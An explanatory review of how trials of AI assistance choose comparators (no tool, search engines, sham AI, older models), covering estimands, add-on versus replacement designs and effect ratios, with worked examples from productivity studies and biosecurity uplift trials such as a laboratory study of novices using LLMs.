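# Active-control comparators in AI assistance trials: search engines, older models and degraded tools

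## Why trials of AI help compare one tool with another

A trial of AI assistance measures how much an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers recruit participants, let some of them use the system on a task, and compare their work with that of participants who do the same task without it. Most recent trials test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Economists run these trials to study productivity, and education researchers run them to study learning. AI developers and governments use them to estimate whether a chatbot would help someone cause serious harm. Researchers call the gain in people's performance from access to an AI system "uplift" and measure it relative to a comparator.

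The comparator is whatever the participants without the AI system get. It can be nothing, but it is often another tool, such as a search engine or an older chatbot. A comparator that is itself a usable tool or activity is called an active control. The measured gain depends heavily on the comparator, so a chatbot that shows a large gain over no tool may show only a small gain over a good search engine.

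### Random assignment and the control group

Suppose a company wants to know whether a chatbot helps its office workers write reports. It could compare workers who already use one with workers who don't, but the early adopters may already be better writers or more comfortable with software. Random assignment removes this problem. The company recruits 200 volunteers, for example, and has a computer randomly choose who gets the chatbot. The two groups are called the arms of the trial, and the arm without the chatbot is the control group. Its reports provide an estimate of what the chatbot users would have written without it. Fast and slow writers end up spread about evenly across the two arms, so a difference between the arms' reports must come from chance or from something that happened after the assignment.

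Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a very similar experiment. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, and gave each of them two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a short report. Between the tasks, they had half the participants register for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and told them they could use it on the second task. The control group averaged 27 minutes on that task. The ChatGPT group averaged 11 minutes less, and its texts received grades 0.45 standard deviations higher.

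GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures are out of date. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) summarizes later experiments that also found gains in customer support and programming, though the gains drop off on tasks that do not suit the tool. Noy and Zhang's design is still instructive, particularly its treatment of the control group. They had this group register for Overleaf, an online editor for technical documents, so that both arms would spend similar time and effort signing up for something. They did not tell the control group that it could use Overleaf on the second task, and fewer than 5% reported doing so. Overleaf therefore equalized little beyond the signup, and the control group wrote with whatever tools it normally used.

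### Blinding and its limits

Blinding means keeping participants, staff or graders from knowing who is in which arm. Drug trials do this with a placebo, a pill that looks identical to the drug but has no active ingredient. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff know who has the real drug, so patients in both arms have similar beliefs about their pill. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* points out that the staff can also give both arms equivalent attention.

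The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, lists several dangers of running a medical trial without blinding. Patients who know they have the active drug may report better results because they expect a benefit, and they may be more likely to stay in the study. Staff may look harder for improvement in these patients.

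Participants in a trial of AI help can tell when they are using a chatbot. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of LLM assistance. The interviewees said that blinding participants was often infeasible because the interaction is explicit, conversational and central to the task. Workers in the control group can often guess which group they are in too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, advises researchers to tell participants about the involvement of AI when seeking consent. A worker who has read the consent form and then finds no assistant on the screen can infer that they are in the control group.

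Graders are easier to blind than participants. In Noy and Zhang's trial, three experienced professionals from the same occupations as the writers scored each text without knowing which arm had produced it. This protects the scores from the graders' opinions of AI, but the writers still knew whether they had ChatGPT. The FDA guideline recommends blinded assessors for drug trials wherever full blinding is impossible, while warning that they leave the other problems unsolved.

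Researchers can partly solve this problem by giving both arms a chatbot and varying only which model answers. They can then keep participants from knowing which model they have. Several of the comparators below rely on this.

### What differs besides the tool

Because the workers in the example know whether they have the chatbot, the arms can differ in expectations, novelty, and attention or time on task, regardless of whether the chatbot's answers are useful.

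An expectancy effect is a change in performance caused by what a person believes about the help available. A worker who trusts the chatbot may tackle the report with more confidence, or may put in less effort. Members of the control group may lose heart because they missed out on the better tool (resentful demoralization), which makes the chatbot look better than it is. They may also work harder to prove that they can keep up (compensatory rivalry), which makes the chatbot look worse. A lack of blinding can therefore bias a trial in either direction, so readers cannot correct for it by discounting every result.

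Expectations do not always produce an effect. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students do a pointing task with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of the three rounds, they falsely told the students that AI was improving the cursor's movement. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but neither their measured performance nor their ratings of workload and usability changed. The study was small, with a sample sized to detect a medium effect, and belief probably affects clicking on targets less than it affects writing a report.

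A novelty effect is a temporary change in performance or effort because a tool is new to the user. Among the participants who received ChatGPT in Noy and Zhang's experiment, 68% had never used it before. The group's excitement and concern about AI's future effects on their occupations both rose during the experiment, but these increases had disappeared two weeks later. The follow-ups were surveys with no new writing tasks, so it is unknown whether any of the gain in speed and quality would have faded too. Unfamiliarity can also hold people back. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among complete novices because they do not know how to use the tool, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning.

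Attention and time on task differ because a chatbot changes how long people work and how they use that time. The difference in length can be modest. In one of the writing experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants with an AI assistant wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes, compared with 20.6 minutes for those without it. People may also divide a fixed period differently. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates a timed assignment on an unfamiliar topic. Students with AI access spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and they reported enjoying the learning more. They also scored higher on a later test taken without AI, but some of that improvement may come from the extra reading rather than from anything the AI explained.

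Researchers can hold time constant. Noy and Zhang required about a fifth of their participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. ChatGPT raised grades in this group by 0.33 standard deviations, which is close to the main result, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Fixing the time also removes a real benefit, since finishing early is one thing office workers want from a chatbot.

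Researchers make a similar judgment about whether to include the effects of expectation in the result. According to Paskov and colleagues, they can treat behavior driven by expectation either as a distortion to minimize or as a normal part of how people use AI. An employer deciding whether to buy the chatbot may be happy to include the effect of users' enthusiasm, at least if the enthusiasm lasts, but a researcher who wants to know how good the model's advice is will want to exclude it.

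### The range of comparators

Researchers can try to remove it by giving the control group something more like the chatbot. The table below shows the main options in the report-writing trial.

| Comparator | What the control group has | What it shares with the tested AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The assignment and a text box | The task and the deadline |
| Usual tools | Word processor, templates, whatever the office normally allows | The task under ordinary working conditions |
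| Search engine | Web search without an LLM | Outside information on demand, and the work of asking for it and judging it |
| Sham AI | A screen labeled as an AI assistant that gives no useful help | The AI label, and perhaps the expectation that comes with it |
| Degraded assistant | A working chatbot with some or all of its advice made worse | The interface, the conversation and the fluent text |
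| Earlier model | An older chatbot | Almost everything, including real help |

Comparators further down the table resemble AI assistance more closely, but the resemblance can be in appearance or in usefulness. A researcher concerned mainly with the effect of participants' belief that they have AI help will prefer sham AI, which looks like AI assistance but is useless. One who wants to know what the chatbot adds to the information already on the web will prefer a search engine, which is useful but does not look like AI assistance.

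These options are also less distinct in practice, because "usual tools" increasingly include AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) describes a field experiment with Microsoft's assistant Copilot at 66 large firms. Workers in both arms could also use other generative AI, such as ChatGPT, so the trial estimated what Copilot added in workplaces where some people may already have had a chatbot. Programming had a version of this problem before LLMs. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that programmers had automatic code completion before Copilot, so the comparison is "always relative to something".

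A control group can also receive something that affects its results. *Considerations of Control Groups* discusses an online experiment in which 44,742 people practiced psychological techniques for a competitive task. The "control group" heard the task instructions again from Michael Johnson, an Olympic gold medalist. This group improved more than the participants who followed instructional techniques, felt more energetic, and put in more mental effort. Hearing from Johnson was evidently a treatment in itself, and readers who assumed that the control group was untreated would have misjudged the techniques.

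### Where active controls come from

AI researchers took the active control from two older fields, which use it for different reasons.

The guideline already mentioned, ICH E10, is the standard reference in drug trials. ICH stands for the International Conference on Harmonisation, a body that aligns drug rules across Europe, Japan and the United States. The conference approved the guideline in July 2000, more than six years after work began. EFSPI, the European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, attributes the delay to the difficulty of the subject. The EMA still lists the guideline as current in Europe on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

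According to E10, a control group lets researchers separate the outcomes the treatment caused from those with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease or the patient's expectations. Patients in a control group may receive a placebo, no treatment, a different dose of the same drug, or another active treatment. E10 also describes a fifth type, the external control, which consists of people outside the trial, such as patients from earlier years. It does not rank one type above the others for every purpose, and it encourages trials with more than one, such as a placebo arm alongside an active one.

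The active control in E10 is usually a drug that already works, and researchers use it to show that a new drug is better or at least about as good. The comparison is unfair if patients in the control group get too low a dose of the old drug, because the new one will look better than it is. The same bias can arise in an AI trial if participants in the control group barely have time to use their search engine. Active-control drug trials are also usually double-blind, so the old drug serves as a benchmark while blinding separately controls for the effects of expectation.

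Psychologists adopted active controls because they could not blind participants to the treatment they received. Daniel Simons, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, said in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* that nobody can use a brain-training program for ten hours without knowing what kind of training it is. Researchers therefore give the control group another activity for the same length of time, such as crossword puzzles or DVDs in memory-training studies and, often, *Tetris* or *The Sims* in studies of action video games. *The design and evaluation of a health education control* explains that psychotherapy trials also use active controls, sometimes called "attentional controls", to account for the general effects of taking part in a program. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013),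 which Simons co-wrote, argues that active control groups are better than groups given no activity, but insufficient unless the treatment and control groups expect the same improvement.

A search engine in an AI trial can serve as the existing treatment that the chatbot has to beat, as in a drug trial, or as an activity that keeps the control group busy, like *Tetris*. Researchers do not always specify which they intend. A search engine used as a benchmark should be as good as what people really use, while one used as a filler activity mainly has to feel comparable to the chatbot.

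Medical trials also indicate how much the choice of comparator can matter. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many trials), sorted trials of group therapy by their comparator. Therapy had a benefit of 0.89 standard deviations over a waiting list or minimal attention from staff, which is above the threshold for clinical importance. The estimate was 0.28 against the usual treatment and −0.12 against active controls, neither distinguishable from zero. The last estimate has a wide interval, from −0.74 to 0.49, and the trials may have differed in their patients and therapists as well as in their comparators. Still, measured effects are usually larger when the control condition is less demanding, as *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a review of trials of therapy delivered by software, also reports.

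## What question each comparison answers

The group-therapy trials estimated several different things, including the benefit of therapy over a waiting list and its benefit over another active program. Those two estimates can differ and both be right.

A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* lists five parts researchers should specify: the people the effect applies to, the conditions being compared, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference or a ratio), and how to handle later events such as participants abandoning the treatment.

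Trials that look identical can have different estimands. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical trials that both compare the same online program for depression with a waiting list, using the same questionnaire after eight weeks. The first trial stops measuring people who quit the program and fills in the missing data using data from people who were still on it, so it estimates what the effect would be if nobody quit. The second measures everyone, including those who quit. The paper also advises researchers to describe everything that each arm receives, including treatments that people may use in parallel. By that standard, "access to a chatbot" is an incomplete description of an arm, because it leaves out whether participants could also search the web.

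### Separating the tool from what comes with it

Let Y(t, x) be the score a worker would get on a report when using tool t in circumstances x. The tool can be nothing, a search engine, an older chatbot or the new chatbot. The circumstances are everything that comes with receiving the tool except the help it provides, such as the worker's expectations, the novelty, and any extra attention or effort. Let x(new) be the circumstances of someone who receives the new chatbot, and x(none) those of someone who receives nothing and may be disappointed. Researchers see only one of these scores for each worker, so they compare averages between the arms.

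Deciding whether an effect belongs in t or x takes some judgment. Time that a worker saves because the chatbot produced a good draft is an effect of the tool and belongs in t, while ten extra minutes spent on the report because the chatbot is new and fun belong in x.

A trial that compares the new chatbot with nothing mixes the chatbot's own effect with any placebo effect. Unblinded medical trials have the same problem, and *Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects* (2016) proposes estimating the placebo effect first, subtracting it, and then estimating the treatment effect from what is left. This works best if the two effects simply add up, which they may not.

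*Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) models a patient's outcome as the sum of a baseline, the effect of the drug alone, the effect of behavior that changes because the patient expects treatment, and an interaction that appears only when the drug and the behavior occur together. In the paper's example, an antidepressant works by reducing social anxiety, so it helps only patients who go out and meet people. Patients who know they have a 75% chance of receiving the drug may go out more than those who know they have a 50% chance, so two properly blinded trials could reach different conclusions about the same drug.

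Researchers randomize twice, first assigning patients to a high or a low probability of treatment and telling them which, then running an ordinary blinded trial within each group. Comparing the placebo patients in the two groups gives the effect of expectation alone. Comparing drug with placebo in the low-probability group gives the effect of the drug when expectations are modest. Any difference between that effect and the drug's effect in the high-probability group is the interaction between drug and expectation.

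Nobody had run such a trial on antidepressants, so Chassang and colleagues compared six existing trials that had used different probabilities. For paroxetine they found only an interaction, of 3.4 points on a 40-point depression scale. For imipramine they found a drug effect and a separate expectation effect of 5.1 points, with no interaction. The patients in the six trials may have differed in other ways, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, also argue that assuming additive effects is risky in trials of behavioral interventions.

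Interactions seem likely with chatbots too. A chatbot may mainly help people who trust it enough to keep asking questions, in which case its effect will be larger among enthusiasts than among skeptics.

### The same chatbot against four comparators

Suppose a trial of report writing has six arms, with these invented mean scores: 50 with no tool, 54 with sham AI, 60 with a search engine, 66 with an older chatbot, 72 with the new chatbot, and 75 with the new chatbot plus search. The table shows the effect of the new chatbot alone relative to each of the first four arms.

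| Comparator | Estimand (average difference) | Invented effect | Differences in x that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Y(new, x(new)) − Y(none, x(none)) | 72 − 50 = 22 | Expectation, novelty and attention, plus any disappointment in the control group |
| Sham AI | Y(new, x(new)) − Y(none, x(sham)) | 72 − 54 = 18 | Few at first, but more once people notice that the sham is useless |
| Search engine | Y(new, x(new)) − Y(search, x(search)) | 72 − 60 = 12 | Expectation and novelty, since search is familiar, and some attention |
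| Older chatbot | Y(new, x(new)) − Y(old, x(old)) | 72 − 66 = 6 | Few if people cannot tell which model they have, otherwise excitement about the latest one |

The sham row lists "none" as its tool because the sham provides no help, so the 4-point difference between the sham and nothing is the effect of circumstances alone. If the sham fools everyone, the other 18 points are what the chatbot's help adds for people who believe they have AI. Some of those 18 points may depend on that belief if the help and the belief interact.

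The search comparison cannot show how much of the 12-point gain comes from better answers and how much comes from enthusiasm. Subtracting the 4 points found in the sham comparison, which would leave 8, would probably remove too much. People with a search engine have expectations too, so the effect of expectations probably differs less between the new tool and search than between the sham and no tool.

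The older chatbot gives the cleanest comparison of the two models, as long as participants don't know which one they have. But the 6-point gain is only relative, and it would look the same if both chatbots made people worse at writing reports and the new one did less damage. Similarly, the FDA guideline notes that a drug trial against an active control measures only a relative effect, and that two treatments can look alike whether both work or neither does.

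All four effects are correct, so a report of any one needs to name its comparator. With the invented numbers, the template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would read roughly, "Among office workers writing short reports, assignment to the new chatbot raised scores by 12 points compared with a search engine, over one session." A real report would add a confidence interval and state how far the result generalizes. The word "assignment" matters because the average includes workers who had the chatbot but ignored it. The same guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main term because it presupposes an improvement, and note that OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions instead of changes in human performance.

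### Adding effects along a chain

Within one trial, these effects add up. The new chatbot's gain over nothing equals its gain over search plus the gain from search over nothing:

72 − 50 = (72 − 60) + (60 − 50) = 12 + 10 = 22

The search group's score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. This is only arithmetic, so it holds even if participants in different arms have different expectations or the effects interact.

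Researchers often want to add gains measured in different trials. Suppose one trial finds that search raises scores by 10 points over no assistance, and another finds that the new chatbot raises them by 12 points over search. The chatbot's gain over no assistance is 22 points only if search would also have raised scores by 10 points in the second trial. If the second trial recruited professional researchers, search might raise their scores by 18 points, and the chatbot's gain over no assistance would be 30. The tasks and conditions also have to match, because a search engine helps more with a factual report written in an hour than with a cover letter written in ten minutes.

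The comparator in the middle of the chain also has to be the same in both trials, and a shared name doesn't guarantee this. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019), a report by an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, cites analyses of treatments for depression and social anxiety. Patients assigned to no treatment improved more than patients assigned to a waiting list, although neither group received therapy. Similarly, a search engine that displays AI summaries is a different comparator from one that only lists links.

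Drug researchers rely on chains like this when they test a new drug against an old one without a placebo group. To conclude that the new drug works, they need to know that the old one would have beaten a placebo in the same trial. Under the FDA guideline, they can infer this only if earlier trials reliably showed the old drug's effect and the new trial closely follows the design of those trials, including the kind of patients, other treatments allowed and outcomes. Even then, they should assume the smallest effect the old drug can be relied on to have. For some conditions, such as depression and seasonal allergies, drugs that are known to work often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials, so researchers generally can't set a reliable minimum.

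These standards will be hard for AI trials to meet. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that comparisons over time are very difficult because people keep becoming more familiar with LLMs. Another said that testing a different model requires a new group of participants, whereas a benchmark can be rerun. A single trial with all the relevant arms avoids comparisons over time but needs a larger sample.

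### Adding a tool or replacing one

In an add-on design, both arms have the usual tools and one arm also has the AI. In a replacement design, one arm has only the AI and the other has only the usual tools. With the invented scores, adding the new chatbot to search raises the score by 75 − 60 = 15 points, while replacing search with the chatbot raises it by 72 − 60 = 12.

The two tools overlap. Search is worth 10 points on its own and the chatbot is worth 22, but together they are worth 25 instead of 32, presumably because each provides some of the same information. The chatbot is therefore worth 22 points to someone with nothing and 15 to someone who already has search. The FDA guideline expects a similar pattern with drugs: add-on trials are generally more likely to succeed when the new drug and the standard one work by different mechanisms. It also cautions that an add-on trial shows only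 that the combination works. (Its "replacement study" is something else, in which patients add a new drug or a placebo to their usual treatment and then stop the usual treatment.)

Results from the two designs can differ by much more than 3 points. A chatbot that is worse than search would show a loss in a replacement trial, but might show a gain as an add-on if people used it for the few things it does well. An add-on can also do harm if people waste time switching between tools or trust the worse of two answers.

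Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used an add-on design. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks over eight weeks. One arm had ordinary internet resources with LLMs blocked, and the other also had LLMs from three leading developers. Participants in the LLM arm made fewer internet searches, so they chose to replace some of their searching with LLM use. They still used the internet, and participants in both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. The trial therefore estimates the effect of giving LLM access to people who already have the internet, and it cannot show how well they would have done with LLMs alone.

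### How ratios depend on the control group

Many trials measure success or failure instead of a score, and researchers often report the result as a ratio, which changes with the comparator even if the chatbot's success rate stays the same. Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task with a chatbot. If 5% succeed with no tool, the chatbot makes success eight times as likely. If 20% succeed with a search engine, the chatbot makes success only twice as likely.

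Differences also depend on the comparator, but they change less than ratios do when the control rate is low. Here the gain is 35 percentage points over no tool and 20 over search. If the rate with no tool were 2.5% instead of 5%, the ratio would double from 8 to 16, while the difference would rise only from 35 points to 37.5. A high control rate limits the ratio, since even a perfect tool can only double the success rate when half the control group succeeds.

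The trial by Hong and colleagues had both kinds of outcome. In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Four more successes in the LLM arm would have raised the ratio to 1.58, turning an apparent disadvantage into an apparent 58% gain. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the LLM arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm, a ratio of 1.25. Four more successes in the LLM arm would have raised that ratio only to 1.34.

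Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). That ratio would raise a 5% success rate to about 7%, a gain of 2 percentage points, and a 50% success rate to 71%, a gain of 21 points.

Ratios can be chained by multiplying them. An increase from 5% to 20% is a factor of 4 and an increase from 20% to 40% is a factor of 2, so the increase from 5% to 40% is a factor of 8. As before, this works only if the people, tasks and conditions are the same. Ratios of test scores also depend on what zero means. A score of 72 is 44% better than a score of 50 only if a score of zero means that the report has no quality at all. Publishing the result for each arm lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

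### Matching the comparison to the decision

Freedland and colleagues concluded that the best comparator is the one that serves the trial's main purpose. In their scheme, no treatment or a waiting list can show whether an intervention works at all. Usual care or a rival treatment can show whether it beats the realistic alternative, and a placebo or a version with one component missing can help explain how it works.

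A company deciding whether to buy the chatbot mostly needs the add-on effect of 15 points, because its workers already have a search engine and will keep it. The 22-point gain over nothing would overstate what the chatbot adds for them. If the company already has the older chatbot and is considering an upgrade, the relevant comparison is between the two models, and the question is whether a 6-point gain justifies the difference in price.

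Deciding whether to release a model is harder. Suppose the invented scores came from a test of how well people perform a harmful task. If a potential attacker would otherwise use the web, the add-on effect is again 15 points. If the older chatbot is already public, the effect of the release is the difference between scores with the new chatbot plus search and scores with the older chatbot plus search. The six-arm trial can't measure that difference because no group had the older chatbot with search.

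Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative gain, which one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described as a "boiling frog" problem. For example, a developer might worry about any gain of 10 points or more. If the older chatbot was 6 points better than search and the new one is 6 points better than the older one, neither release reaches that limit, but together they add 12 points. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish the control group within a study from the baseline used to compare results across studies, and the experts they interviewed wanted researchers to state both. A developer could keep search as a fixed baseline while also measuring what each new model adds.

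Another expert said that safety studies often measure how well people use AI now, even though the decision depends on how well they will use it after several years of practice. Changing the comparator would not fix this, because the gap is in the population part of the estimand.

The consequences of using a weak or strong comparator also depend on the decision. A weak one may lead a company to buy a chatbot it doesn't need. One stronger than anything an attacker would have may lead a developer to underestimate a risk.

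Researchers who study how AI help works can use comparators that nobody would choose in practice, such as a sham. Freedland and colleagues observed that arguments about comparators are often really about a trial's purpose, and that changing the comparator to satisfy critics can leave the original question unanswered. If a reviewer persuades a company to replace the search group in its chatbot trial with a sham group, the trial will no longer show whether the chatbot is better than search.

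## Internet-only control groups in tests of misuse risk

Studies of whether AI could help someone cause serious harm usually compare people who have AI and the web with people who have only the web. Textbooks, scientific papers, instructional videos and a good deal of dangerous information are already online. If the control group had no tools, researchers would credit the chatbot with everything an attacker could have looked up, and almost any model would appear dangerous.

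An internet-only arm excludes the gain that participants could have got from the web alone. A developer can influence the remaining gain by withholding the model or adding safeguards to it. These measures do not change the web, so they can prevent only the harm that depends on what the model adds.

Researchers can't recruit real attackers or have volunteers build weapons, so they ask volunteers to write plans, answer difficult questions, or do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The best-known trials concern biology, and their results depend heavily on which of these tasks the researchers chose.

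### Early studies of written plans

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams spend up to seven weeks planning a fictional attack, some with the internet alone and others with an LLM as well. RAND, which published the report, summarizes the result as no measurable change in risk from the LLMs of the time. OpenAI published a similar study that year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Experts with GPT-4 and the web scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those with the web alone, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

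In a 2025 Anthropic trial, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules.

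These groups were small, and a good written plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the practical work. Their trial, the previous section's example of an add-on design, took place in summer 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

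Participants attempted five tasks related to building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Three formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a test of how much RNA a sample contained. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and choose their materials. They could try each task as often as they liked.

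All participants received four hours of training in how to use LLMs before a statistician assigned them to arms. About half of them therefore learned to use a tool that they were not allowed to use for the next eight weeks. Because both arms received the training, a difference between them could not be due to it, as it could have been if only the LLM arm had attended.

The 76 people in the internet-only arm could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. The 77 people in the LLM arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

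As reported above, 5.2% of the LLM arm and 6.6% of the internet-only arm completed the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
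| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. The clearest is in cell culture, where the LLM arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues looked only at the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with LLMs and 62.5% without, a significant difference. Dropping people after assignment can unbalance the arms, although 64 remained in each.

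The pooled estimate reported above is a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at least a little. The upper end of the 95% credible interval is about 2.6-fold, so a larger gain on such tasks is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

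### Progress short of completion

A completion rate doesn't distinguish someone who fails at the last step from someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The LLM arm was ahead at every step except the final step of molecular cloning. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that LLM access helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

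The figure of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps within a task are cumulative and the same people attempted all four tasks. Anyone who reaches the fifth step also counts toward the first four, so an early lead can persist through the rest of the task. Results were less uniform on the four milestones, one per task, that Hong and colleagues had chosen before the trial began. The LLM arm did better on three of them, but the arms were nearly level on virus production, at 13.0% with LLMs and 13.2% without.

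In molecular cloning, participants in the LLM arm submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those in the internet-only arm, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate because the models often recommended wrong ones. A novice who can't recognize a wrong answer may reach the same obstacle earlier without getting any further.

Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress still matters because people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible for someone with more than eight weeks, but the trial did not follow participants beyond that. It seems less plausible when the remaining obstacle is one the models handle badly.

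### How beliefs about LLMs changed

Hong and colleagues asked the LLM arm how much LLMs were helping, and asked the internet-only arm how much LLMs would have helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM arm came to see LLMs as less helpful, while the internet-only arm became more convinced that LLMs would have made a difference.

The LLM users had discovered the models' mistakes, while the internet-only group had spent weeks on difficult work imagining a tool they had been trained to use but couldn't have. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the LLM users' disappointment probably wasn't due only to harder work. The two arms clearly held different beliefs about AI even though both had web access, and a single questionnaire in the second week would not have shown how those beliefs changed.

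LLM use also varied, from participants who barely used the models to one who went through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the amount of use was not randomized, and struggling participants may have asked more questions.

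The trial therefore estimates the effect of giving novices access to LLMs, including the effect of using them poorly. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. They may underestimate what a model can do for practiced users, or for people using tools that other developers have since built around it.

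### When the control rate is wrong

Researchers need to guess the control group's success rate before a trial starts to work out how many participants they need. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people per arm, the trial would have had 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

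The predicted success rate for the internet-only arm was close for cell culture (53% predicted, 55% actual) but much too high for molecular cloning (58.5% predicted, 18% actual) and virus production (42% predicted, 12% actual). With two of the three parts this hard, few people in either arm could finish the sequence.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed control success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. The trial was designed to detect almost a tripling of the odds, so it could easily have missed a relative effect of that size.

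The result is more informative as a difference in percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of LLM access on completion runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. This excludes anything close to the 21.6-point gain in the original plan, but LLM access could still have doubled a low completion rate. The trial therefore gives good reason to worry less that mid-2025 chatbots would let a large share of novices do this work in eight weeks, though it is inconclusive about whether they multiply a rare ability.

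Outside experts also misjudged the control group's success rate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only arm and 27% for the LLM arm. The virologists' medians were 30% and 40%. They were further off about what novices could do with the web alone than about how much LLMs would add.

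Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak, deliberate or accidental, in 2028. Among the 65 who responded again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to suppose that a later trial found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. They evidently considered the trial relevant to the real risk, though a hypothetical fivefold gain in the laboratory only roughly doubled their initial estimate of 0.3%.

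An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), gave a three-day task with harmless bacteria to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished. After a second attempt the totals were three and four, so the control group's success rate was too high to leave much room to see an effect. Staff had also helped people who got stuck, which may have raised the success rate in both groups.

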